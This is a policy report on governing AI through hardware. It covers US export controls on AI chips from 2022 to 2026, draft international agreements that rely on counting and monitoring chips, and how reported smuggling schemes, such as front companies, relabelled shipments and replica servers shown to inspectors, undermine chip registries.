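# Tracking AI chips for international agreements, and how smuggling undermines it

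## AI chips, export controls and the idea of governing AI through hardware

Compute governance is the attempt to steer AI development by controlling or monitoring computing power (compute). Many proposals for an international agreement on AI rely on it. Training the most capable models takes very large numbers of specialised processors, which inspectors can count.

Suppose two states agree that neither will train an AI model above a certain size. Each gives the other a list of its AI chips and the buildings that house them, and inspectors visit the buildings and confirm that the listed chips are there. But one state also has 100,000 unrecorded chips that smugglers brought in over several years under false paperwork. Even after the inspections, the other state cannot know whether its partner is keeping to the limit.

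No such agreement is in force, but many chips have already been smuggled. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, studied the smuggling in *Diversion and resale* (2026). Its central estimate is that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025.

### Chips, training and the units of compute

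An AI chip is a processor built for training or running AI models in data centres. The best known descend from the graphics processing unit (GPU), which Nvidia introduced in 1999 for computer games. A GPU performs a great many calculations at once, which is what neural networks, the technology behind most current AI, require. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), Nvidia turned its investment towards AI after researchers at the University of Toronto used its chips in 2012 to build AlexNet, a program that learned to recognise what is in a photograph. The most important Nvidia chips in this report are the H100 and H200, from the Hopper generation, and the newer B200, from the Blackwell generation.

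During training, a model learns from large amounts of data by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers. Running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write code, is called inference. A leading training run uses tens of thousands of chips, while a single copy of the trained model may need only a few dozen. But companies run many copies for many users, so inference takes up most AI compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate by Amazon's cloud division that inference made up 90% of the division's machine-learning workload. The same data-centre chips can usually do either job, which complicates any agreement that limits training alone.

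The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on the kind of number computers use for fractions. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, and the speed of a chip or cluster of chips in FLOP per second. Governments have set legal thresholds in both units. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, and owners to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, until the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. A cluster at the American threshold, running at full speed, would take 10^6 seconds, or a little under twelve days, to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. At 40% of full speed, it would take about a month.

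Chips differ in speed, so a bare count of them means little. Epoch AI therefore converts them into H100-equivalents:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)

Both speeds refer to operations on 8-bit numbers, a compact format that AI companies now use widely. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is convenient but rough. It relies on the manufacturer's specification and leaves out memory and the connections between chips, so two stocks with the same total may differ in what they can train. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts all the AI compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents.

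### Why compute and not data or algorithms

AI developers need compute, data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues give two reasons for regulators to concentrate on compute. The first is that compute greatly affects how good a model is. The compute used for notable models doubled about every six months and grew 350-million-fold in 13 years, because developers kept finding that more of it produced better models. The second is that compute is practical to control, because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and has a concentrated supply chain. Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties and no other input "high" on any. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but the reasons behind them are concrete.

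Large clusters of AI chips can be detected because they need industrial buildings, large electricity supplies and permits. In 2023, Amazon's cloud division announced a cluster of 20,000 H100s. A server with eight of these chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the whole cluster needs more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. Sastry and colleagues concede that detection has limits. An owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and a satellite image of a building doesn't show what its computers are doing. If developers learned to spread training across many small sites, there would be less to see at each one.

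Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip decides who may use it, if necessary by unplugging the network cable. A chip running one user's calculation is also unavailable to everyone else. By contrast, anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost once they are public. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. But physical possession also lets the buyer of a smuggled chip shut out an arms-control inspector as easily as a lawful owner can shut out a prohibited user.

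Officials can count chips, and each chip model has a known speed, memory and connection bandwidth. There is no comparable measure of human talent. Citation counts, the nearest substitute, vary between fields and favour older researchers.

A registry of the world's chips would depend on the chip supply chain. Its narrowest point is lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. TSMC, in Taiwan, relies on these machines to make the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. In 2020, TSMC held about 90% of the market for contract manufacturing of chips in the most advanced size classes, and Samsung held the rest.

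AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory placed close to the processor. Three companies supply it. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) gives their estimated revenue shares for the second quarter of 2026 as 50% for SK hynix, 33% for Samsung and 18% for Micron (the figures add up to 101%).

Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips. In the last quarter of 2025 it shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents, or 65.5% of the total for five designers, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google followed with 976,000, then AMD with 226,000, Amazon with 221,000 and China's Huawei with 132,000. An often-repeated figure of above 90% was Nvidia's share of data-centre GPUs when Sastry and colleagues wrote, and it leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

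A handful of firms could account for nearly every advanced chip when it is made, but tracking chips after they are sold is much harder. Ownership is also fairly concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together hold 71% of AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. But the remaining 29% still amounts to millions of H100-equivalents spread across many owners.

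Ansari (2026) warns in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the period in which a few manufacturers dominate is getting shorter, while the technical tools a treaty would need are years from readiness. Huawei's output is still small, about 3% of the five-company total, but no American or Dutch rule on finished chips applies to it directly.

A broader objection to governing AI through hardware is that the compute that goes into a model is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. Better algorithms get more out of the same hardware, so a fixed compute threshold goes out of date, and some specialised models could do serious harm with little compute. Sastry and colleagues accept these points, and add that careless monitoring could expose private data or give too much power to whoever controls the chips. They conclude that rules should apply to industrial-scale compute and leave small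 users alone. An agreement with that scope would miss some dangers, such as harmful specialised models that need little compute.

### US export controls from 2022 to 2026

The United States has made the largest attempt to control AI chips. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, cut off sales to China of the chips most relevant to AI. It also restricted the equipment and software that Chinese firms would need to make their own. BIS tightened the rules and widened their scope on 17 October 2023.

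The controls define restricted chips by performance, so companies can design products that stay within the limits. Nvidia designed the H20 for China this way. Chinese buyers imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, around 220,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's estimate, between the chip's introduction in 2024 and April 2025, when the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on it as well. Three months later the administration reversed its decision and assured Nvidia that shipments could resume (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). China then restricted H20 imports itself, so trade did not simply resume.

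In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers and required licences for advanced chips worldwide. In May, under the new administration, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to approved customers in China and that the United States would take 25% of the proceeds. In January 2026 BIS began to consider licence applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case. The government granted licences in May, and Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) puts H200 sales in China at less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter. Sales of licensed Hopper products then rose to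 $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company had stopped these shipments. According to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Kress gave no reason and did not make clear whether the halt was permanent.

Until then, the controls dealt mainly with where a chip went. Chinese companies could still rent time on chips in, for example, Malaysia, and many did. BIS closed much of that route with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, which the law firm Morrison Foerster analyses in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country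 under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit width of its calculations. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers above that level have 90 days to obtain a licence.

BIS also began to require licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion, but excluded qualifying buyers based in the United States. The same rule formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Nvidia followed with its own measures on 30 November. *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (Stepansky, 2026) reports that the company will require specialised cloud providers to verify the identity and location of the people who use its advanced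 chips. Congress is considering bills that would go further.

As of the start of December 2026, American companies may sell the H200, the MI325X and similar chips to China with a licence, though Nvidia has no current plans to ship any. This easing does not cover Blackwell chips such as the B200. The US government has lifted its restriction on the H20, and the Chinese government has discouraged buying it. Within about twenty months, the US government restricted one chip, lifted that restriction, allowed sales of a better chip and then restricted the rental of chips abroad, all without needing China's consent.

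### Export controls and agreements

An export control differs from an international agreement because one state can impose it alone. That state applies the law to its own sellers, and to foreign resellers where it can reach them, to keep something from another state. China has accepted no duty under the American controls and has objected to proposals to tighten them. Epoch AI points out that it is not illegal in China to sell a chip that the United States forbids for export. The Chinese authorities therefore have no obligation to search for smuggled H100s, and some Chinese companies have good reason to want them.

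Under an agreement, the United States and China would each have to declare their chips, including those designed and made at home, and let the other side check. The United States would have to open its own data centres to some form of scrutiny, which its export controls do not require. China would have to declare its Huawei chips, which American sales records do not cover. Researchers' draft agreements differ on how this would work, and Ansari describes the international proposals as still conceptual or in early negotiation.

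The two instruments share a practical problem. Ansari observes that export controls depend on the ability to confirm who is using a chip after its sale, and to notice when it passes through a third country to a forbidden buyer, but that they provide neither ability. An agreement would need the same abilities, so the American experience with export controls is the best evidence available.

Smugglers today evade a foreign law, for customers whose own government has not promised to stop them. If that government signed an agreement, it might police its importers, and smuggling might fall. It might also decide to cheat, with far greater means of concealment than any private broker. The rate of smuggling under export controls doesn't show which would happen. Chips already smuggled would already be in the country when the two states signed. Their owners bought them through intermediaries and have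 had good reason to keep quiet about them, so even a government that meant to comply could hand over an incomplete list of its chips.

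## How an agreement based on counting chips would work

An agreement would start with each state listing its chips. Most of the remaining work is checking whether the lists are complete. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft a treaty that sets out, article by article, how to do this. They want governments to halt progress towards AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Under their treaty, the United States and China would lead the agreement, and each would have a veto over the technical body that coordinates the checks.

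Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist yet. Their draft is still a good example because it attaches a number or deadline to most steps. Negotiators who found it too strict could raise the numbers and keep the procedure.

### Setting the limits

The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no permission. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Many of these are free to download, so a ban on using them would be unenforceable. The draft instead caps further training of existing models at 10^23 FLOP.

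These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times what the draft would allow. Scher and colleagues chose low limits partly because nobody knows how large a training run has to be to become dangerous, and partly because algorithms keep improving. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, 10^24 FLOP would be enough in two years to do what takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP today. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training algorithms, which Scher and colleagues admit is controversial.

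Inspectors cannot see a training run from outside, so the draft also limits hardware. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, which would have cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility. Chips count as one cluster if they share a site, are connected by fast data links, or work together on one task. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so someone with a small private cluster could cross the lower training limit but would struggle to cross the upper one.

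Negotiators would also have to agree on the unit. The draft defines an H100-equivalent by the speed of 16-bit operations, whereas Epoch AI uses 8-bit operations. Both definitions count an H100 as one unit, but they can give different totals for other chips.

### Declaring existing chips

Each state would have 120 days after the agreement takes effect to find every cluster on its territory that exceeds the limit and submit a register. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. The state would have to update it at least every 90 days. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could usually stay where they are, with monitoring equipment added. Owners of clusters with fewer than 1,000 would have to move their chips to larger monitored sites, but could keep using them remotely. A broken chip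 would count as working until officials had overseen and certified its destruction. Otherwise an owner could write a chip off, repair it and use it unobserved.

Under the timetable in an appendix to the draft, authorities would have clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Finding the rest, between 16 and 100, would take up to two years. But a state would have to submit a full register by the 120-day deadline, so the first register would probably be incomplete even if nobody in government was cheating.

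Scher and colleagues argue that old chips are worth searching for even though new ones will soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. A hidden stock of 100,000 H100s can train the same model whether the world has 20 million chips or 200 million.

### Following new chips from the factory

Inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the fabrication of its processor and high-bandwidth memory through testing, packaging and assembly, until workers installed it in a declared facility. If inspectors could not track a plant's output, the plant would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally sell chips to one another if they gave 14 days' notice of each transfer and let inspectors watch it. Members would normally refuse to sell chips to anyone outside the agreement.

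The number of factories is manageable, at fewer than 20 fabrication plants according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). Many of the most important are in Taiwan, which could hardly sign a treaty led by China and the United States in the ordinary way. Scher and colleagues cite a precedent in which Taiwan, though not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear sites under a three-way arrangement with the United States.

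*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) also borrows from nuclear policy but relies more on incentives. Under its proposed "Secure Chips Agreement", only states with certified AI regulation could import advanced chips. Members would start with unique chip identifiers and a registry, then add custody records and random audits, and later add security features to the chips. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The incentive to join is weaker for a state that can buy smuggled chips or make its own.

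### Confirming the declarations and checking use

Inspectors would visit the declared sites and check that a random sample of the listed chips was there. Cameras could then show whether anyone removed chips between visits. But sampling cannot reveal chips that the owner left off the register. To find those, Scher and colleagues propose that authorities compare the register with several years of sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. Inspectors could also demand access to suspicious sites that no state had declared.

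The remaining step is to check what the declared chips are doing. The draft provides for on-site inspectors, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and re-running declared work to see whether it gives the declared result. Inspectors could also limit the data links between groups of chips, because training currently needs much faster links than inference. If none of this gives enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off.

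One method is to add up the hours a facility's chips were available and subtract the hours its declared work needed. Using Scher and colleagues' assumptions about chip speed, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 H100-hours. A facility with 1,000 H100s has 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month, so a banned run of that size would leave 39% of them unaccounted for. A run of 10^22 FLOP would use only 0.4%, which could easily be within the measurement error.

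### Three tasks and eight proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reduce all of this to three tasks:

- **Stop the misuse of monitored chips.** This succeeds if no monitored facility breaks the agreement.
- **Stop new chips from escaping.** This succeeds if all new chips above the threshold end up in monitored facilities.
- **Find existing chips that are hidden.** This succeeds if no facility above the threshold remains unknown.

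Smuggling defeats the last two, because a chip that smugglers divert on its way from the factory has escaped, and one they diverted years ago is part of the hidden stock. Monitoring may still work perfectly on the declared chips, but then, as Koopmanschap and Barten put it, the regime covers only the compute that its members choose to show.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the other tasks do. As better algorithms reduce the compute needed, inspectors have to look for smaller facilities that are harder to tell from ordinary buildings. Tracking new chips should stay feasible for longer because few companies make them. In the worst case, governments could stop production. But Koopmanschap and Barten consider only technical feasibility and assume that each state carries out its measures properly. They leave open how the United States and China would check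 each other's enforcement, which is where smuggling would matter most.

They also tabulate the measures in eight proposals, including the works by Scher and colleagues and by Scher and Thiergart. The other six are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* by Wasil and colleagues, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), and *Verification for International AI Governance* by Harack, Trager and colleagues. Four of the eight focus on verification methods and set no thresholds.

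| Proposal | Training banned above (FLOP) | Training licensed or monitored above (FLOP) | Registry of chip locations | Tracking of chip production | Detection of illegal chip trade | Search for hidden facilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none set | no | yes | no | no |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | yes | no | no | yes |
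| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Wasil and colleagues | none set | none set | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Harack and colleagues | none set | none set | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Baker and colleagues | none set | none set | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Scher and Thiergart | none set | none set | yes | yes | no | yes |

The compute thresholds in the proposed bans differ by a factor of 1,000, so a hidden stock of chips matters much more under some than others. A run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy 100,000 H100s for about four months, which makes a few hundred smuggled chips close to irrelevant under the looser proposals, but they would violate the Scher draft. The limits on cluster size also vary. If the figures refer to 16-bit operations, Miotti and colleagues would require a licence for clusters of roughly 100 H100s or more and Aguirre for roughly 1,000 or more, while the Scher draft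 sets its limit at 16.

Seven of the eight proposals include a registry, but only two include measures to detect illegal trade in chips. Scher and Thiergart write that inspections of declared sites can work only if someone prevents smuggling, but according to Koopmanschap and Barten, Scher and Thiergart's proposal includes no measure to detect illegal trade. The proposals by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Aguirre include no way to look for hidden facilities.

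### The arithmetic of a count

A count of the world's chips rests on a simple identity:

chips made = declared chips + destroyed chips + unaccounted chips

Inspectors would know or estimate the first three quantities, and the unaccounted chips are whatever is left. Nobody has yet declared anything under an agreement, but Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to show how far public information goes. Of 20.2 million AI chips made, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them. If the traced chips stand in for declared ones, and if nobody has destroyed any, then:

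20.2 million = 15.7 million + 0 + 4.5 million

So 22% of the total is unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million of these chips to China and 3.36 million to other owners, including some smaller companies whose names are known. They think further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips, or 5% of the total, unaccounted for. They describe the figures as numbers of chips, but the total closely matches Epoch AI's estimate of the world's stock in H100-equivalents, so the figures probably measure computing power rather than the number of physical chips an inspector would find.

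Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres identifies specific buildings, but it covers only 15% of the 20.2 million.

Even a 1% error in the count is about 200,000 H100-equivalents, enough to fill two very large data centres or more than 12,000 clusters at the draft's limit of 16. Inspectors calculate the number of unaccounted chips by subtraction, so a mistake in any other figure carries over into it. If their estimate of past production is off by 1%, they will either search for 200,000 chips that never existed or miss 200,000 that do.

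Destroyed chips are another source of error. The draft's certificates would cover chips scrapped after the agreement began, but chips scrapped earlier may have left no paperwork. A state with a secret stock could claim it had scrapped those chips before the agreement. Manufacturers' lists of serial numbers would help, since inspectors could ask about specific missing chips instead of arguing over a total.

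### Chinese-made chips

The equation works only if inspectors know how many chips factories have made. Inspectors could compare the records of Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers to count Nvidia's chips, but would depend largely on Chinese records to count Huawei's. Chips made in secret would be missing from both sides of the equation, so it would still balance.

At its late-2025 rate, Huawei ships more than 500,000 H100-equivalents a year, or about 2.6% of the world's stock. China could hide roughly 200,000 H100-equivalents without smuggling anything by leaving two-fifths of one year's production out of its declaration.

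Any count that the United States could trust would therefore need Huawei's past production and sales records, and inspectors inside the Chinese plants that make and package its chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge China's emerging supply chain but still consider monitoring feasible. They suggest monitoring the production of high-bandwidth memory and processors first, then the later stages. As a cross-check, inspectors who knew how much memory had reached Chinese packaging plants could estimate the largest number of AI chips those plants could have finished. Koopmanschap and Barten add that a secret factory for advanced AI chips is not feasible today because of its size and complexity, though it would become more feasible if simpler chips were enough to break an agreement.

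China would have similar doubts about American chips. Processors that Google or Amazon designs for its own use and never sells leave no sales records for a foreign inspector to check. Each side would also have to rely on hardware that the other had designed. Baker and colleagues list such untrusted supply chains as a severe problem for any check that relies on security features built into AI chips.

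### Why track chips and not buildings

Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both chips and data centres, but think chips are the more reliable target, even though a large data centre is easier to see. Their main reason is that developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. Instead of building one data centre with 100,000 H100s, a state could use 20 sites with 5,000 each. If the split made training 30% more expensive, a determined government could still afford it. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, similar to 5,500 American homes, and Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide a site of that size.

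Searching for buildings would also mean inspecting many that have nothing to do with AI. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that non-AI work uses more than 80% of data centres' power. Some of the buildings house classified government networks, and few states would willingly let foreign inspectors into them. The agreement regulates the chips themselves, which inspectors can start counting at the factory.

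This argument is good for new chips but weaker for chips that have already gone missing, because nobody can follow those from the factory any more. Scher and Thiergart expect lost or stolen chips to be hard to find, since from a distance they look like other computers. Inspectors would have to look for the buildings that house them instead.

### Guarding against a single failure

Harack and colleagues conclude that no single check is good enough to support an agreement. They make deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can train large models across scattered sites with little loss of efficiency. On these assumptions, they find that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. This sounds more pessimistic than the Scher draft, which would begin immediately with on-site inspectors and switch off any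 chips they could not check. The two differ largely because of cost and secrecy. Harack and colleagues want methods acceptable even in sensitive facilities, such as those of militaries and intelligence agencies.

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification:

- security features inside AI chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, power use
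- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies

In principle, inspectors could use any one layer to check everything that matters: whether declared work is what its owner claims, whether it follows the rules, whether declared chips are also doing undeclared work, and whether there are hidden clusters. Several layers are much harder to evade than one. If three layers each had a 50% chance of exposing a hidden cluster, and their failures were independent, all three would miss it only one time in eight. But a cheating state will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to catch, so a regime is only as strong as its ability to detect that violation.

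Baker and colleagues' proposals are weakest at dealing with hidden clusters of chips that smugglers have already moved. Security features can disable a chip used in violation of the rules only if the manufacturer built them in, and outside devices can monitor a chip only after someone has found it. Baker and colleagues would also check the whereabouts of random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, but they concede that existing chips would be a challenge. They treat satellite images and inspections of suspicious sites only as supplements.

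Any of the people working on a secret AI project might reveal it, and large AI projects have needed many people. The published credits list 287 contributors for OpenAI's GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Baker and colleagues warn that a government could choose a small, closely watched team instead, and that automation may reduce the number of people it needs.

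## How chips leave the legal supply chain

A treaty registry would have to track each chip through every sale between the factory and the data centre. No company or agency does this under today's export controls. Each seller knows its own customer but may know little about what that customer does with the chips.

Diversion is the movement of a chip away from its declared buyer, place or use. Smuggling is diversion that physically takes chips into a country to which exporting them is illegal.

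### Who knows where a chip is, and who is liable

Some data-centre operators buy directly from Nvidia. Others buy from companies that build Nvidia's chips into servers, such as Supermicro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE. The rest use intermediaries. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a market with only a few major distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. These rarely sell to the final customer and instead supply many small resellers around the world. At its longest, the chain looks like this:

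| Handover | Who knows where the chip is afterwards | Who is liable if somebody later diverts it |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia sells the chip to a server builder | The builder | Nvidia, but only if it knew |
| The builder sells the server to a distributor | The distributor | The builder, but only if it knew |
| The distributor sells it to a reseller | The reseller | The distributor, but only if it knew |
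| The reseller sells it to a data-centre operator | The operator | The reseller, but only if it knew |
| The operator installs the server or sells it on | The operator, or its buyer | The operator, if it makes the forbidden sale |

American law makes Nvidia or a server builder responsible for what happens after a resale only if it had "knowledge" that the buyer meant to divert the chips. Under BIS guidance, a seller who sees warning signs, such as a very large order from a firm with no data centre, must ask questions and may not "self-blind" by avoiding information. But a seller who asks and receives a plausible false answer has probably met the standard.

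Foreign resellers are liable too, because US export law applies to the goods wherever they go. BIS can fine a foreign company on its own authority, but to put a person on trial, the Justice Department must indict the suspect and have them arrested or extradited. American investigators have the most trouble reaching the companies furthest down the supply chain, which also have the most opportunity to divert chips. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that anyone could trace chips through foreign companies without formal cooperation between governments, because tracing them would require access to those companies' records and perhaps their buildings.

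Before goods leave the United States, the exporter must file the shipment's details electronically, and BIS, the Census Bureau and customs officers can read them. Together, these filings show what a buyer has received over time, but not what is still in the buyer's building. BIS requires inventory logs only from data centres in a programme for pre-approved data centres.

### Front companies and false papers

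Most of what is publicly known about diversion comes from charges that prosecutors have not yet proved. The case of Alan Hao Hsu, who ran the company Hao Global near Houston, is an exception. Hsu and the company pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export on 10 October 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. More than $50 million was wired to them from China, prosecutors say. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, and the court set sentencing for 18 February 2026.

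Prosecutors called Hao Global a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources" (KEDT, 2025). They accused Hsu of buying the chips from a supplier in North Carolina and lying on the shipping documents about the goods and their recipients. To the supplier, this was a sale between two American companies.

Far fewer chips may have reached China than the $160 million would buy. Epoch AI counts only 1,776, the number believed to have arrived there according to the plea deal. At about $25,000 each, the price implied by two other cases in Epoch AI's list, $160 million would buy about 6,400 chips. The rest may have gone elsewhere or never left the United States. Agents seized more than $50 million worth of chips in the wider investigation.

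The same investigation led to charges against two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan. Prosecutors allege that Gong's associates used straw purchasers, people who buy on behalf of a hidden customer, and told sellers that the chips were for users in the United States or other permitted countries. Workers at American warehouses allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "Sandkyan", and the export papers listed the contents as generic computer parts. Yuan allegedly helped recruit people to inspect the relabelled chips for a logistics company in Hong Kong, and agreed to tell them not to mention China. Prosecutors say that when federal officers detained some of the equipment, Yuan discussed what story might get it released.

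Other schemes route chips through a third country. In the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, prosecutors accuse three people of seeking millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian hardware company and planning to ship them to China through Thailand. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says a shell company or distributor usually imports the chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them and sends them on to China, and then the shell company disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

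### The pass-through buyer in the Supermicro case

The largest prosecution so far concerns servers from Supermicro, a Californian company that builds machines around Nvidia's chips. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* summarises the indictment, which a court in Manhattan unsealed in March 2026. The defendants are Yih-Shyan Liaw, who co-founded Supermicro and sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

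Liaw and Chang allegedly directed executives of a company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order the servers as if for its own use. Supermicro assembled many of them in the United States and shipped them through its Taiwan site to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Supermicro's compliance staff had to approve the sales, so the defendants and the executives allegedly gave them false records naming Company-1 as the end user.

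Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers this way in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. In the indictment, which Epoch AI quotes, they also say that Company-1 could not have stored or used so many servers and that most of them went to China. Epoch AI therefore assumes that smugglers diverted between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth. It estimates that the full amount would have bought about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents.

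Prosecutors say that once the real servers were gone, the defendants filled Company-1's storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas to show inspectors. Supermicro's auditors visited in August 2025. Before a later inspection by the US Commerce Department, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked some of the same replicas, used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto them, and put them back in Supermicro boxes. The warehouse's surveillance cameras filmed them. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) dates the staging to December 2025 and adds that Sun allegedly made false statements to the Commerce officer. According to Avellar and Grunewald, one of the defendants posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm.

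On 8 October 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, and Chang is a fugitive. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, which blames "three rogue individuals" for getting round its compliance process.

### Cloud companies that import more than they install

A cloud company is a convenient buyer for a smuggler because it has a legitimate reason to order tens of thousands of chips. Megaspeed, founded in Singapore in 2023, operates data centres in Malaysia. A press investigation that Epoch AI quotes found that by November 2025 Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of hardware, including at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia catalogued the servers and racks at Megaspeed's sites and found the equivalent of about 86,000 GPUs.

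The difference is 50,000 chips, or 37% of the imports. Epoch AI thinks most of them were Blackwell chips, which would make them equivalent to about 111,000 H100s. Some or all of the missing chips may be in storage rather than smuggled, because servers often stay in boxes for weeks or months before anyone installs them, and a company that is expanding quickly may have many waiting. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the 50,000 went to China.

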